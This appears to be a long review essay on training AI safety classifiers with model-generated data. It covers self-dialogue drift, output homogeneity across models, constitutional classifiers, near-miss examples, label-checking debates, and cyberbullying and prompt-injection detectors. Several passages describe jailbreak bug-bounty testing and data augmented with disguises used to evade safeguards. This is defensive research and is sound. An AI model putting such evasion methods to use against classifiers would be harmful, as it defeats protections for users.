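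Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) explains the pattern as a slight leaning in the model's character that grows through repetition. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the 30th reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message ($1.1^{30}\approx 17$). This is plausible for tone but doesn't seem to hold for opinions. When Ko and Geiping's models talked without assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support for the statements instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

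Newer Claude models end their conversations with themselves differently. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations with each of several models. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular discussion of how to stop. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping measured the same habit in its debates, a quite different set-up, which suggests that the habit is a stable trait of that model.

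In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message self-dialogues with each of seven models and still found the bliss pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three models from other companies (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) also showed it, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The disagreement with Anthropic may come partly from different definitions. Anthropic describes all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted calmer meditative language.

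Conversations between models can also become similar or repetitive. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations that models had with themselves. Each model tended to reach a similar end state from five different opening prompts. One pair finished by repeating the line "Grades are local" to each other. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models with no system prompt became repetitive. Its limit of 50 tokens per message often cut sentences short, which may have contributed to the repetition.

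### Long dialogues in a training set

The short dialogues of Martin and Roger and *YouthSafe* should contain less of this drift, because most of it takes more turns to develop. Ko and Geiping's debates, for example, began in a shared region and separated gradually. The risk is greater for datasets about slow manipulation, emotional dependence or attacks spread over many messages, because those harms only occur in long conversations.

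Letting the speakers stop may help. When Anthropic let the two copies of Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually without reaching the spiritual phase. A fixed length forces the models to continue after they have run out of things to discuss. But if they can stop, a harmful conversation that should develop slowly might also end too soon.

Long dialogues can also change how a generator responds to harmful requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished self-dialogues before dangerous science questions and found that the share of safe answers rose in all five models that had room to improve. The rise was larger after dialogues that reached the bliss state, but most of those dialogues came from different models than the others did. With DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful answers less common. If the effect holds more widely, an ordinary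 chatbot used as a generator would tend to comply less in late turns than in early ones, and the data would contain few examples of harmful requests that succeed after a long conversation. The experiments did not include helpful-only models, which might not be affected.

### The same answer from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models to generate data adds less variety than one might expect. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chats, such as requests for slogans, stories and advice, and selected 100 for close study. More than 70 models answered each of these 100 requests 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 of the models. They then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

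Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which chooses words in a way meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

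Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models' scores for answers correlate with human judgments. People rated 750 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs, with 25 people judging each item. The scores came from six reward models, four judge models and 56 ordinary language models, which were scored using perplexity. The correlations dropped substantially when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality, or only answers people disagreed about.

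They conclude that such models are poorly calibrated when several answers are about equally good. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because when answers differ little in quality, an imperfect scorer's correlation with human ratings will fall even if its errors are no larger than before. Whatever the cause, labels for such answers are less reliable. A preference dataset in which both answers come from one generator probably contains many close pairs, and if a model labels them, its choices may reflect the model's own preferences more than differences people would notice.

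### A stricter comparison

For scale, Jiang and colleagues compare the similarity of 0.8 with that of random pairs of answers, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Most of the random pairs answer different requests. For example, one answer might introduce an invented religion while the other discusses oxygen in the atmosphere. Any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike by comparison.

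Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models with a stricter baseline. They looked for pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests, and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer for 15 requests.

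| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude Fable 5) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (separated by clustering) | 32% |
| Same request and model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, min-p sampling) | 61.2% |

So the threshold is poor at separating repeated ideas from different ones. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline does not explain the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 within newer models, so the problem seems to persist.

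They are also more cautious about the finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight of the 25 models. If every model wrote in a completely separate style, all 50 answers would come from one model, and if the models were interchangeable, about 22 of the 25 would appear. Eight is between these extremes, and nobody knows how many writers would appear if the answers came from 25 people instead.

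Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the most striking plot in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which answers to "Write a metaphor about time" form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. They collected 750 answers to this request from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the description of two clusters, but answers with one dominant idea and some rare ones are hardly more varied. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so answers to other requests are probably more varied.

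It is unclear whether people would repeat one another less, since comparing time to a river is a very old human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without that comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that models repeat one another's ideas more than chance and a shared request would explain, but perhaps no more than people do. A safety dataset is at risk either way, because if 15 generators all produce the same scam scenario most often, combining their output will not make that scenario much less dominant. This is an inference from metaphors and ordinary requests, as neither study looked at harmful ones.

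### Similar answers from recognisable authors

These findings are compatible with the evidence that a classifier can often tell which model wrote a text. The classifier needs only a small difference that recurs, and two models' answers can have such a difference while being alike in most other ways.

Suppose that an answer's embedding has length 1, and that 75% of its squared length comes from what all models share when they answer that request, 5% from the model's own usual way of answering it, and 20% from random variation. If these parts are at right angles to one another, the expected similarity is 0.80 between two answers from the same model and 0.75 between two answers from different models, so similarity alone barely distinguishes the models.

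But the 5% points in the same direction every time. If the random part spreads evenly over 100 directions, its standard deviation along any one of them is $\sqrt{0.20/100}\approx 0.045$. The distance between two models' average answers is $\sqrt{2\times 0.05}\approx 0.32$, about seven times as large. A classifier that used only the position along the line between those averages would almost never confuse the two models. Real habits vary with the topic and are harder to separate, as the overlap between Ko and Geiping's regions suggests.

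The similarity between embeddings also depends much more on topic than on wording. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests and found an average similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. An idiosyncrasy such as a favourite opening phrase could therefore occur throughout a dataset without noticeably affecting its similarity scores. A developer who checks variety with embeddings alone would miss it, but a safety classifier might still learn it during training.

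The models' opinions are also partly shared and partly individual. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six companies a survey about human nature, morality and society with 119 possible positions. The models gave the same answer on about half of the positions, but their other answers differed consistently enough to tell them apart when the survey was repeated. For example, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism. On a separate questionnaire, the eight models as a group described the world as less good and less safe than a self-selected, mostly American sample of 5,171 people did. Using several models to write training data can dilute a leaning that only some of them have, but not one they all share.

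### Prompting for variety

Jiang and colleagues see changes in training as an important part of the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a much easier option, rewording the request. They tried five alternatives to the plain wording of the metaphor task, using 12 topics and 15 models. These included asking for a creative metaphor, telling the model to think of what most language models would write and then choose something else, and casting the model as a poet known for startling imagery.

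All five prompts raised the measured variety, and the poet prompt raised it most. Schaeffer and colleagues' main measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings span. The poet prompt raised it from 17 to 29 on average for a single model's answers, and from 44 to 120 for all the models' answers together. Longer answers cannot explain the gain, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

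The effect on ideas was smaller. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. To count ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues used the effective number

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. Three equally common ideas give $N=3$, and one dominant idea with a few rare ones gives a value closer to 1. The poet prompt raised $N$ from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea also roughly doubled, which makes the count less certain, and nobody checked whether the answers were any good.

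When a dataset comes from one model, asking that model for originality mostly varies the wording and makes it repeat its most common idea somewhat less often. More varied wording is useful because it gives a classifier fewer stock phrases to rely on. But a real request for help with a phishing email would be unlikely to contain startling imagery, and a prompt that pushes the model away from its most common answer could also push it away from what people most commonly ask.

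Asking for many options at once may be a better way to get new ideas. In 132 of the 750 answers about time, the model offered several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons that Schaeffer and colleagues counted, 26 appeared only in those answers. The effective number of comparisons was 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor and 6.2 among all 750. Martin and Roger's pipeline already does something similar, since it lists its scenarios before writing any dialogue and uses them equally often. Rare scenarios therefore appear as often as obvious ones, which would not happen if the generator chose a scenario separately for each dialogue.

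Using several generators can add further variety in wording, provided each one writes both harmful and harmless dialogues, so that no model's habits predict the label.

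## Safety classifiers generated from a written policy

Varied wording helps a safety classifier only if the training data also covers the right subjects and has correct labels. When developers generate the data from a written policy, its coverage and labels depend on what the policy lists and how closely the generator follows it.

### Anthropic's policy and pipeline

Sharma and colleagues call their policy a constitution. The version for chemical weapons has a harmful list, which covers acquiring, making and delivering certain internationally controlled chemicals, and a much longer harmless list. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as batteries and cooking, and everyday requests, such as gardening advice. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as those involving phishing scams and fake IDs, because this classifier isn't meant to block them.

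Some of the everyday entries, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", reuse terms from the harmful list, presumably so that a word like "purification" doesn't predict the label on its own.

A helpful-only model writes queries for all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Augmentation then adds versions of the examples that are translated, paraphrased, or disguised in ways people use to get past safeguards. Sharma and colleagues then add large pools of harmless text so that the classifiers don't block ordinary users. One classifier reads the user's input, and another scores the reply while the chatbot is still writing it.

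The same model writes examples for both labels, so a classifier cannot infer the label from the model's writing habits alone. The pools of harmless text weaken this protection because they come from other sources and have no matching pools of harmful text. A classifier could learn to treat text that doesn't resemble the model's writing as harmless, and then miss harmful requests from real people.

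Results from a bug-bounty programme suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none got detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts. About 14% succeeded against a chatbot with ordinary safety training, compared with 0.5% with both classifiers added. Some participants had used language models to develop their attacks, so not all the prompts were purely human-written.

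### Refusals of ordinary requests

The first version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, because Sharma and colleagues had put robustness to attacks first when they designed it and set its thresholds. For the next version, they expanded the harmless list, added more kinds of augmentation and reset the thresholds. The false positive rate was then about 1.74% with a policy covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a policy covering only chemical weapons, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

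Higher thresholds alone would have reduced refusals and let more attacks through. But the improved version also stopped more of the participants' prompts than the first one, so it must have become better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Sharma and colleagues report that classifiers are less robust without a harmless list, and that more training data and more kinds of augmentation generally help. They don't report how much each change contributed to the improvement, so it is unclear how much came from the longer harmless list.

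They also chose the thresholds partly on real conversations from WildChat. A classifier trained on generated text may give real text systematically higher or lower scores. Setting the threshold on real chats corrects for this shift, but it can't fix a classifier that ranks real conversations in the wrong order.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a refusal rate of only 0.05% on production traffic for the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The drop may not be due to better training data, because the system's design is also different. It judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, and a first stage that uses little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

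### Errors that start in the generated data

Sharma and colleagues trace several kinds of error to the synthetic data. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and classifiers trained on such replies perform worse. For example, if a refusal stays in the data with a harmful label, a classifier could learn to flag the chatbot's refusals. Weak generated attacks can also do more harm than good, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Vague or incomplete harmless categories make classifiers refuse harmless queries.

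They also advise keeping the harmless queries in this attack data away from the boundary between harmless and harmful, because queries near it make the data noisy. They acknowledge that they have not tested all of this advice in controlled experiments.

### Classifiers that learn a different rule

Martin and Roger's pipeline generates 100 scenarios for each label, then uses all 200 with both labels. The same situations therefore appear in harmful and harmless dialogues, so topic alone is a poor guide to the label. Reusing scenarios probably also creates more mistakes for the grading model to catch, since a scenario written for a harmless dialogue may not suit a harmful one.

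The researchers trained one classifier only on dialogues about computer security. In these dialogues, the rules "this is a harmful request about computer security" and "this is a harmful request" pick out the same examples, so the training loss cannot distinguish between them. The classifier learned something closer to the broader rule. Although its prompt asked only about cyber harm, it also began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation. They call this overflowing.

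The other failure, called sticking, appears when the conversations stay the same but the question changes, as with the question of whether the user was French. The original model had answered such questions correctly. Sticking was not a problem in tests on records of AI agents at work, which look quite different from the training dialogues.

Martin and Roger attribute both failures to the model inferring its task from the training examples instead of the prompt. When every example has the same prompt, the model can ignore it and still learn to give the right answers. In ordinary instruction data, each request asks for something different, so a model that ignores the request will usually get the answer wrong. Further training on such data teaches the model to use the prompt again.

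Martin and Roger's choice of instruction data probably helps as well. They took requests from a public collection, discarded the answers, which various GPT models had written, and had the original Qwen3 model answer instead. Training on those new answers should make the classifier behave more like the original model, which followed its prompts. Little in them contradicts what the classifier has learned about cyber harm, which may be why its performance on that task fell only slightly. They did not test this explanation directly.

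The order of training matters too. In one experiment, 3,000 classification examples contributed one token each to the loss, while 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million tokens in total. The classification examples had much less effect when Martin and Roger shuffled the two sets together, but their benefit remained when the model was trained on them first and on the instructions second.

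Rewording the classification prompt, a common robustness check, would miss both failures. Martin and Roger found that rewording did not change performance, but a classifier that ignored its prompt would also pass this test. Asking a different question about the same conversations would reveal more.

Learning a broader rule can be useful. A model trained only on cyber harm got better at spotting AI agents that take dangerous actions nobody requested, improving 75% as much as it would have with direct training on that task. For a classifier with a narrow purpose, though, Anthropic's policy contains another possible remedy for overflowing. It lists phishing and fake IDs as harmless for a chemical-weapons classifier, which provides the examples that separate the narrow rule from the broad one. These examples would not prevent sticking, because the question would not change during training.

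### Harmless examples close to harmful ones

Sharma and colleagues' advice about the boundary seems to conflict with the main idea of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes two open classifiers from Astroware AI. The dataset contains 1.26 million prompts, of which 47.9% are harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The policy has 2,940 narrow subcategories, and for each harmful subcategory the generator writes a near miss, a harmless prompt with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The near miss for an arson request might be a fire investigator's question about accelerants. If "accelerant" occurs under both labels, the classifier has to use the purpose of the request.

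For both labels, the generator also imitates the length and tone of real prompts from existing datasets, so that phrasing typical of a language model doesn't reveal the label.

The smaller model's average F1 score on seven benchmarks is 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight competing models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The smaller model's false positive rate is 4.3%. But the main results don't include a version trained without the near misses, so they cannot show how much the near misses contribute.

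Some of the prompts the generator imitates come from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks, which also complicates the comparison. The larger model has its biggest leads over the best rival on two of these four, ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard (7.3 points). The overlap doesn't explain all the results, since the model also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not a listed source, and trails the best rival on Aegis, even though Aegis is a listed source.

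The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which a model disagreed with a benchmark, using their own policy as the standard. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark errors, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. By that standard, most of the false alarms were real errors, which near-miss examples should prevent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also documents a shortcut that the developers created by accident. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" a probability close to 1 of being unsafe. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well.

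This seems to have fixed the problem for some languages but not others. In the multilingual evaluation, the smaller model flagged 22.5% of harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, about the same as in English (22.1%). But it flagged 68.5% of those in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% of those in Southeast Asian languages. The cause is unclear. The developers attribute the higher rates to these two groups having the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data, but in their own figures the shares are 28.7% and 30.1%, higher than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) or for the European group (26.7%). A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause misses than false alarms.

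### Debates over labels

Near misses are useful only if their labels are right, and a generator is especially likely to mislabel them. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between models to check the labels. The generator chooses a label and writes a borderline example of it, with a reason. An advocate model always defends the label, while two judges assess the example for up to two rounds and can change their verdicts. If both judges accept the label, the example enters the training set. Otherwise the generator revises the example in response to their objections, or eventually discards it.

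Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks, such as recognising whether a text contains health advice. They also trained classifiers on data with other kinds of label checking or none:

| Label checking | Accuracy on human-annotated tests | Accuracy on generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| The generator criticises and revises its own examples | 53% | 65% |

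The tests contain roughly equal numbers of each label, so guessing would give about 50%. The classifier therefore learned very little about the human-annotated cases from borderline examples with unchecked labels. Borderline examples can be valuable, but only with reliable labels. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's advice and the design of *HaloGuard 1.0*, which also uses a model to check each example against the policy.

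The ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect) shows that the checking procedure as a whole matters, but not whether the debate does, because no version used two judges who voted without hearing an advocate or each other. It also doesn't measure the generator's biases. GPT-5-mini wrote the examples and played the advocate and both judges, so if it consistently misread a policy, all of them would probably agree on the wrong label.

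A classifier can nevertheless outperform the model that wrote its data. On the human-annotated health tests, GPT-5-mini scored 73%, while a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 89% after training on the checked examples. GPT-4.1-nano scored 99% on the generated health tests, but those tests were probably easier. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, also did better on them (97%) than on the human-annotated ones (85%). The 99% therefore need not mean that GPT-4.1-nano had learned the generator's habits.

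The debate can also make the training data easier. One of the four policies concerns customers who repeat or rephrase the same message. In one generated chat, the customer asked whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing bets lowers it. The judges disagreed about whether these were repetitions, so the generator replaced one of the questions with an unrelated one about cashing out. This made the label clearer but removed the borderline case. If this happens often, checked data will have some of the same coverage gap as the data from Martin and Roger, who prompt their generator to avoid grey areas.

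### Seventy-four generators

A debate between copies of one model leaves that model's habits of wording in the data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the writing among 74 open models. Its classifiers protect AI agents against harmful requests, such as those to steal data or misuse tools. Each model writes pairs of risky examples and near misses for each of 185 types of risk. One model's habits should then appear under both labels and in only a small part of the data.

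This works less well if some generators produce valid examples for only one label. Not all of the 74 generators produced valid risky examples for every type of risk. A model that often refuses to write risky examples will contribute mostly harmless ones, and the classifier could then learn to treat that model's style as a sign of safety. The pipeline reduces this problem by balancing the generators in a second round of writing.

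The labels also come from a much narrower group of models than the wording does. Two Qwen models check each example in turn, and the pipeline discards any example whose label they reject. The pipeline is therefore likely to discard cases that Qwen models judge differently from other models, however many generators wrote the examples.

The largest classifier has an F1 score of 97.0 on a benchmark of user requests that the same team generated, and 91.3 on one that the team adapted from five public datasets. The difference is greater than it looks, because 67% of the examples in the adapted benchmark are risky and a classifier that flagged everything would score 80.5. The false positive rate is more informative. It follows from the precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct), the recall $R$ (the share of risky examples caught) and the numbers of risky and harmless examples, $N_+$ and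 $N_-$:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{N_+}{N_-}\,R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

With the published figures, this gives about 4% on the team's own benchmark and 33% on the adapted one.

The generated training data does not explain all of this increase. The rate also rises from about 2% to 51% for Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that was not trained on the data. The harmless examples in the adapted benchmark are evidently difficult, or some of their labels are wrong. Seven models, including the two Qwen models that had checked the training data, decided the labels in both benchmarks by vote.

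One ablation shows more clearly how well the data transfers. Li, Yi and colleagues left Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained small classifiers on its internal activations, using the *SingGuard-NSFA* data. The F1 score rose by 17.6 points from 67.7 on their own benchmark, but by only 3.0 points from 82.3 on the adapted one, where there was less room to improve. The false positive rate on the adapted benchmark also rose, from about 51% to 64%, so the new data made the system more likely to flag harmless text from other sources.

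These results are for the dataset as a whole. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports three ablations, but none measures the benefit of using many generators. That would require training one classifier on examples from a single generator and another on the same number of examples from all 74, with the same pairing and label checks.

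## Harm detectors trained on role-played chats and tested on real ones

A developer can estimate how many errors a generator's habits cause by training one detector on generated conversations and another on human-written text, then comparing their errors on conversations between people. Research on cyberbullying includes both detectors. *YouthSafe* and *Fence* deal with situations closer to those of a deployed chatbot, but each lacks part of the comparison.

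### Cyberbullying chats from three generators

In *SynBullying*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) had language models write group chats in which teenagers bully a classmate. Each chat has a victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok-2 each wrote 40 chats, and a single model wrote all eleven parts in each chat. The prompt described one of four scenarios, such as a shy boy inviting his classmates to his ballet performance. It also presented the task as academic research and asked for plenty of profanity. When a model refused, the researchers sent the prompt again.

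The authentic data consists of ten WhatsApp chats in which teenagers acted out the same scenarios in the same kinds of role. The teenagers were role-playing too, so the results may not carry over to spontaneous bullying. Experts labelled the teenagers' 2,192 messages as harmful or harmless, and GPT-4o labelled the generated ones. When GPT-4o also labelled the teenagers' messages, it agreed with the experts 83% of the time but labelled more of them harmful (36.4%, compared with the experts' 30.3%).

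The models made different mistakes. An automatic detector found 19.2% of the teenagers' messages toxic, compared with 2.0% of GPT-4o's, 15.4% of Llama's and 39.8% of Grok's. General insults were the most common abuse in all four sets of chats. Grok and Llama overused sexist insults and insults about relatives, while GPT-4o underused body-shaming and calls for others to join in. Llama's and Grok's messages were about twice as long as the teenagers'.

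A follow-up paper, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), examined how each role behaves. The victim's teenage supporters joked in 5.4% of their messages and issued more commands and accusations than the bullies did. The generated supporters hardly ever joked and mostly defended the victim. Defence or apology made up 25% of the supporters' messages in the teenagers' chats, 71% in GPT-4o's, 81% in Llama's and 99% in Grok's. Three raters, who did not know which chats were generated, found bullying in every short excerpt from the teenagers', Llama's and Grok's chats, but in only two-thirds of the excerpts from GPT-4o's.

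### Errors on the teenagers' messages

For *SynBullying*, Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to judge one message at a time, and tested it on the teenagers' chats. When the training data also came from those chats, they held out each of the ten in turn for testing, and the F1 score was 68.2. Training on generated chats lowered the score to 53.4 for Llama's, 50.5 for Grok's and 49.0 for GPT-4o's, even though each generated set contained more messages than the teenagers' chats. A rule that flagged every message would score 46.5.

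The accuracy figures, 80.7% for authentic training and 71.9%, 57.7% and 53.7% for the generated sets, help to show what went wrong. If $F$ is the F1 score, $A$ the accuracy and $h$ the share of messages that are harmful (0.303 here), the share of harmful messages that a classifier catches is

$$R=\frac{F(1-A)}{2h(1-F)}$$

The share of harmless messages a classifier flags then follows from its accuracy. The results are approximate because the published scores are averages over many runs. The classifier trained on real chats caught about 68% of the harmful messages and flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. The one trained on GPT-4o's chats caught about 73% of the harmful messages but flagged about 55% of the harmless ones. For Grok's chats, the figures were 71% and 48%. The classifier trained on Llama's chats flagged fewer harmless messages (20%) than those two, but caught only 53% of the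 harmful ones.

The classifier trained on GPT-4o's chats probably raised false alarms because the harmful messages in those chats were so mild. GPT-4o labelled 34.5% of the messages as harmful, but the toxicity detector flagged only 2.0%. A classifier that learns to treat mild unkindness as harmful will flag a lot of ordinary teenage conversation. The reverse test fits this explanation, since the classifier trained on the teenagers' messages caught only about 28% of the messages labelled harmful in GPT-4o's chats. Grok's chats could also cause false alarms, but for a different reason, which is that 53.6% of their messages are labelled harmful.

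Kazemi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the generated chats, which did not fully capture the range of real harmful content, and cite GPT-4o's safety training as a reason its chats were mild. They did not correct the differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much style, missing abuse and labels each contributed. The comparison also favours the authentic training data, because it comes from the same role-play project as the test chats.

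Training on both kinds of chats avoided most of the damage from using the language models' chats alone, but improved little on using the teenagers' chats alone. The F1 score was 68.7 with Llama's chats added to the teenagers', 67.7 with Grok's and 65.8 with GPT-4o's. The half-point gain from adding Llama's may well be chance, since there were only ten test chats.

### How much the labels contribute

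*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text. It kept the human-labelled test fixed and changed the training data. Training on authentic messages with human labels gave 81.5% accuracy. When language models labelled the authentic messages, accuracy was between 75.2% and 79.1%. Training on generated chats gave 75.8% accuracy when Llama wrote them, 70.4% when GPT did and 54.2% when Grok did.

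Poor labels could therefore explain a loss as large as Llama's, but not one as large as Grok's. Llama's result is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that called every message harmless would be right about 69.7% of the time. Llama's chats improved on that baseline by about half as much as authentic data did, and GPT's barely improved on it. Llama was the best generator in both studies, but GPT and Grok changed places, even though the studies used similar data and were done by largely the same researchers.

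Other research on labels alone has had mixed results. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), labels from a small 3-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy on e-commerce texts from 96.3% to 66.1%. Classifiers trained on model-written labels also did badly on rare categories in a toxicity dataset, a serious weakness when the rare category is the harmful one. But the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers that matched human-labelled baselines after training on labels that several models agreed on.

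### Young people's chats with AI

The real part of the *YouthSafe* dataset comes from 15 teenagers and young adults, who shared 344 of their conversations with chatbots. The researchers cut these into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 23% of them unsafe. For the generated part, GPT-4o wrote scenarios based on patterns in the real chats, and DeepSeek R1, chosen because it refused less often than other models, wrote the dialogues. Three language models then voted on whether each exchange showed the intended risk. On a sample of 1,720 exchanges, their verdicts closely matched those of human experts.

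Removing the generated data from training reduced the classifier's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.76, while removing the real chats reduced it only to 0.85. Without the generated data, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.67, probably because the real chats contain so few examples of some risks. They include only 23 exchanges with bias or stereotyping and none with impersonation, compared with 601 and 43 in the generated data. Without the real chats, recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

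These scores do not show how well the classifier works on real users, because 2,124 of the 2,921 test exchanges are generated and *YouthSafe* gives no separate score for the 797 real ones. A classifier trained only on generated exchanges is therefore tested mostly on exchanges from the same generators. The paper also describes the training set as containing all 8,450 generated exchanges, although 2,124 of them should be in the test set. An overlap between the two sets would inflate the scores, but the overall totals suggest a mistake in the description instead.

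The labels also create a possible shortcut, because about 79% of the generated exchanges are unsafe, compared with 23% of the real ones. If the test set has the same proportions, a rule that flagged every generated exchange and no real ones would have an F1 score of about 0.84. The version trained without real chats could not have learned this rule, and it still scored 0.85. The full version could have learned it, so its higher precision may come from recognizing harmless teenage conversation better or from treating the style of real chats as a sign of safety. Separate scores for real and generated exchanges would help distinguish these explanations.

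Some kinds of harm are missing from both training and testing. The dataset covers 78 of the 91 risks in the taxonomy. Several of the other 13 concern company practices, such as collecting data without consent, which a dialogue can't easily show. The models also consistently refused to write chats in which an AI initiates abusive sexual interactions or produces hate speech. For ethical reasons, the researchers decided against writing such examples by hand, so the test cannot show whether the classifier would recognise them.

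### Generated attacks and real queries

Unlike *YouthSafe*, *Fence* (from JPMorgan Chase) tests its classifiers on real queries, all labelled by humans. The two classifiers protect internal financial applications. One detects prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions) in a search engine for financial reports, and the other detects off-topic queries to a chatbot about cash management. The harmless training queries are real and the harmful ones are generated, with 500 of each for the prompt injection classifier and 250 of each for the off-topic classifier.

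Three models work in a loop to improve the harmful queries. A generator writes them from a description of what to block and a sample of real harmless queries. A discriminator then receives one real and one generated query, picks out the generated one and explains its choice. An optimiser uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next batch has fewer features that mark it as generated.

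The prompt-injection classifier scored 92 out of 100 on the main measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. If it had only learned to recognise machine-written text, it would have labelled nearly all the real attacks safe and scored about 45. It also did better than GPT-5.2, which scored 73 when prompted to do the same job without extra training.

The off-topic classifier scored 66, and its accuracy of 76% was slightly below the 77% it would have reached by labelling every query safe. These figures imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others. Prompt injection may be easier to generate because an attack has to include some attempt to change the chatbot's behaviour, whoever writes it. Realistic off-topic queries have to match what else a bank's customers tend to ask.

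When the developers generated training data in a single pass, without the loop, the prompt-injection score fell to 86 and the off-topic score to 45, about what a classifier would score by calling everything safe. They attribute the loop's advantage to its queries being more like real ones. This greater similarity would weaken the shortcut in training data where only the harmful queries are generated, but the loop may also have changed what the queries were about. The off-topic test has only 200 queries. Neither classifier has a version trained on real harmful queries for comparison, so it is unclear how much worse the generated ones are as training data.

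The table compares the three systems using scores from 0 to 100. The last column gives the score for the better of two trivial rules, flagging everything or flagging nothing.

| Detector | Human-written share of test | Human-written training only | Generated training only | Both | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynBullying*, Llama (F1) | 100% | 68.2 | 53.4 | 68.7 | 46.5 |
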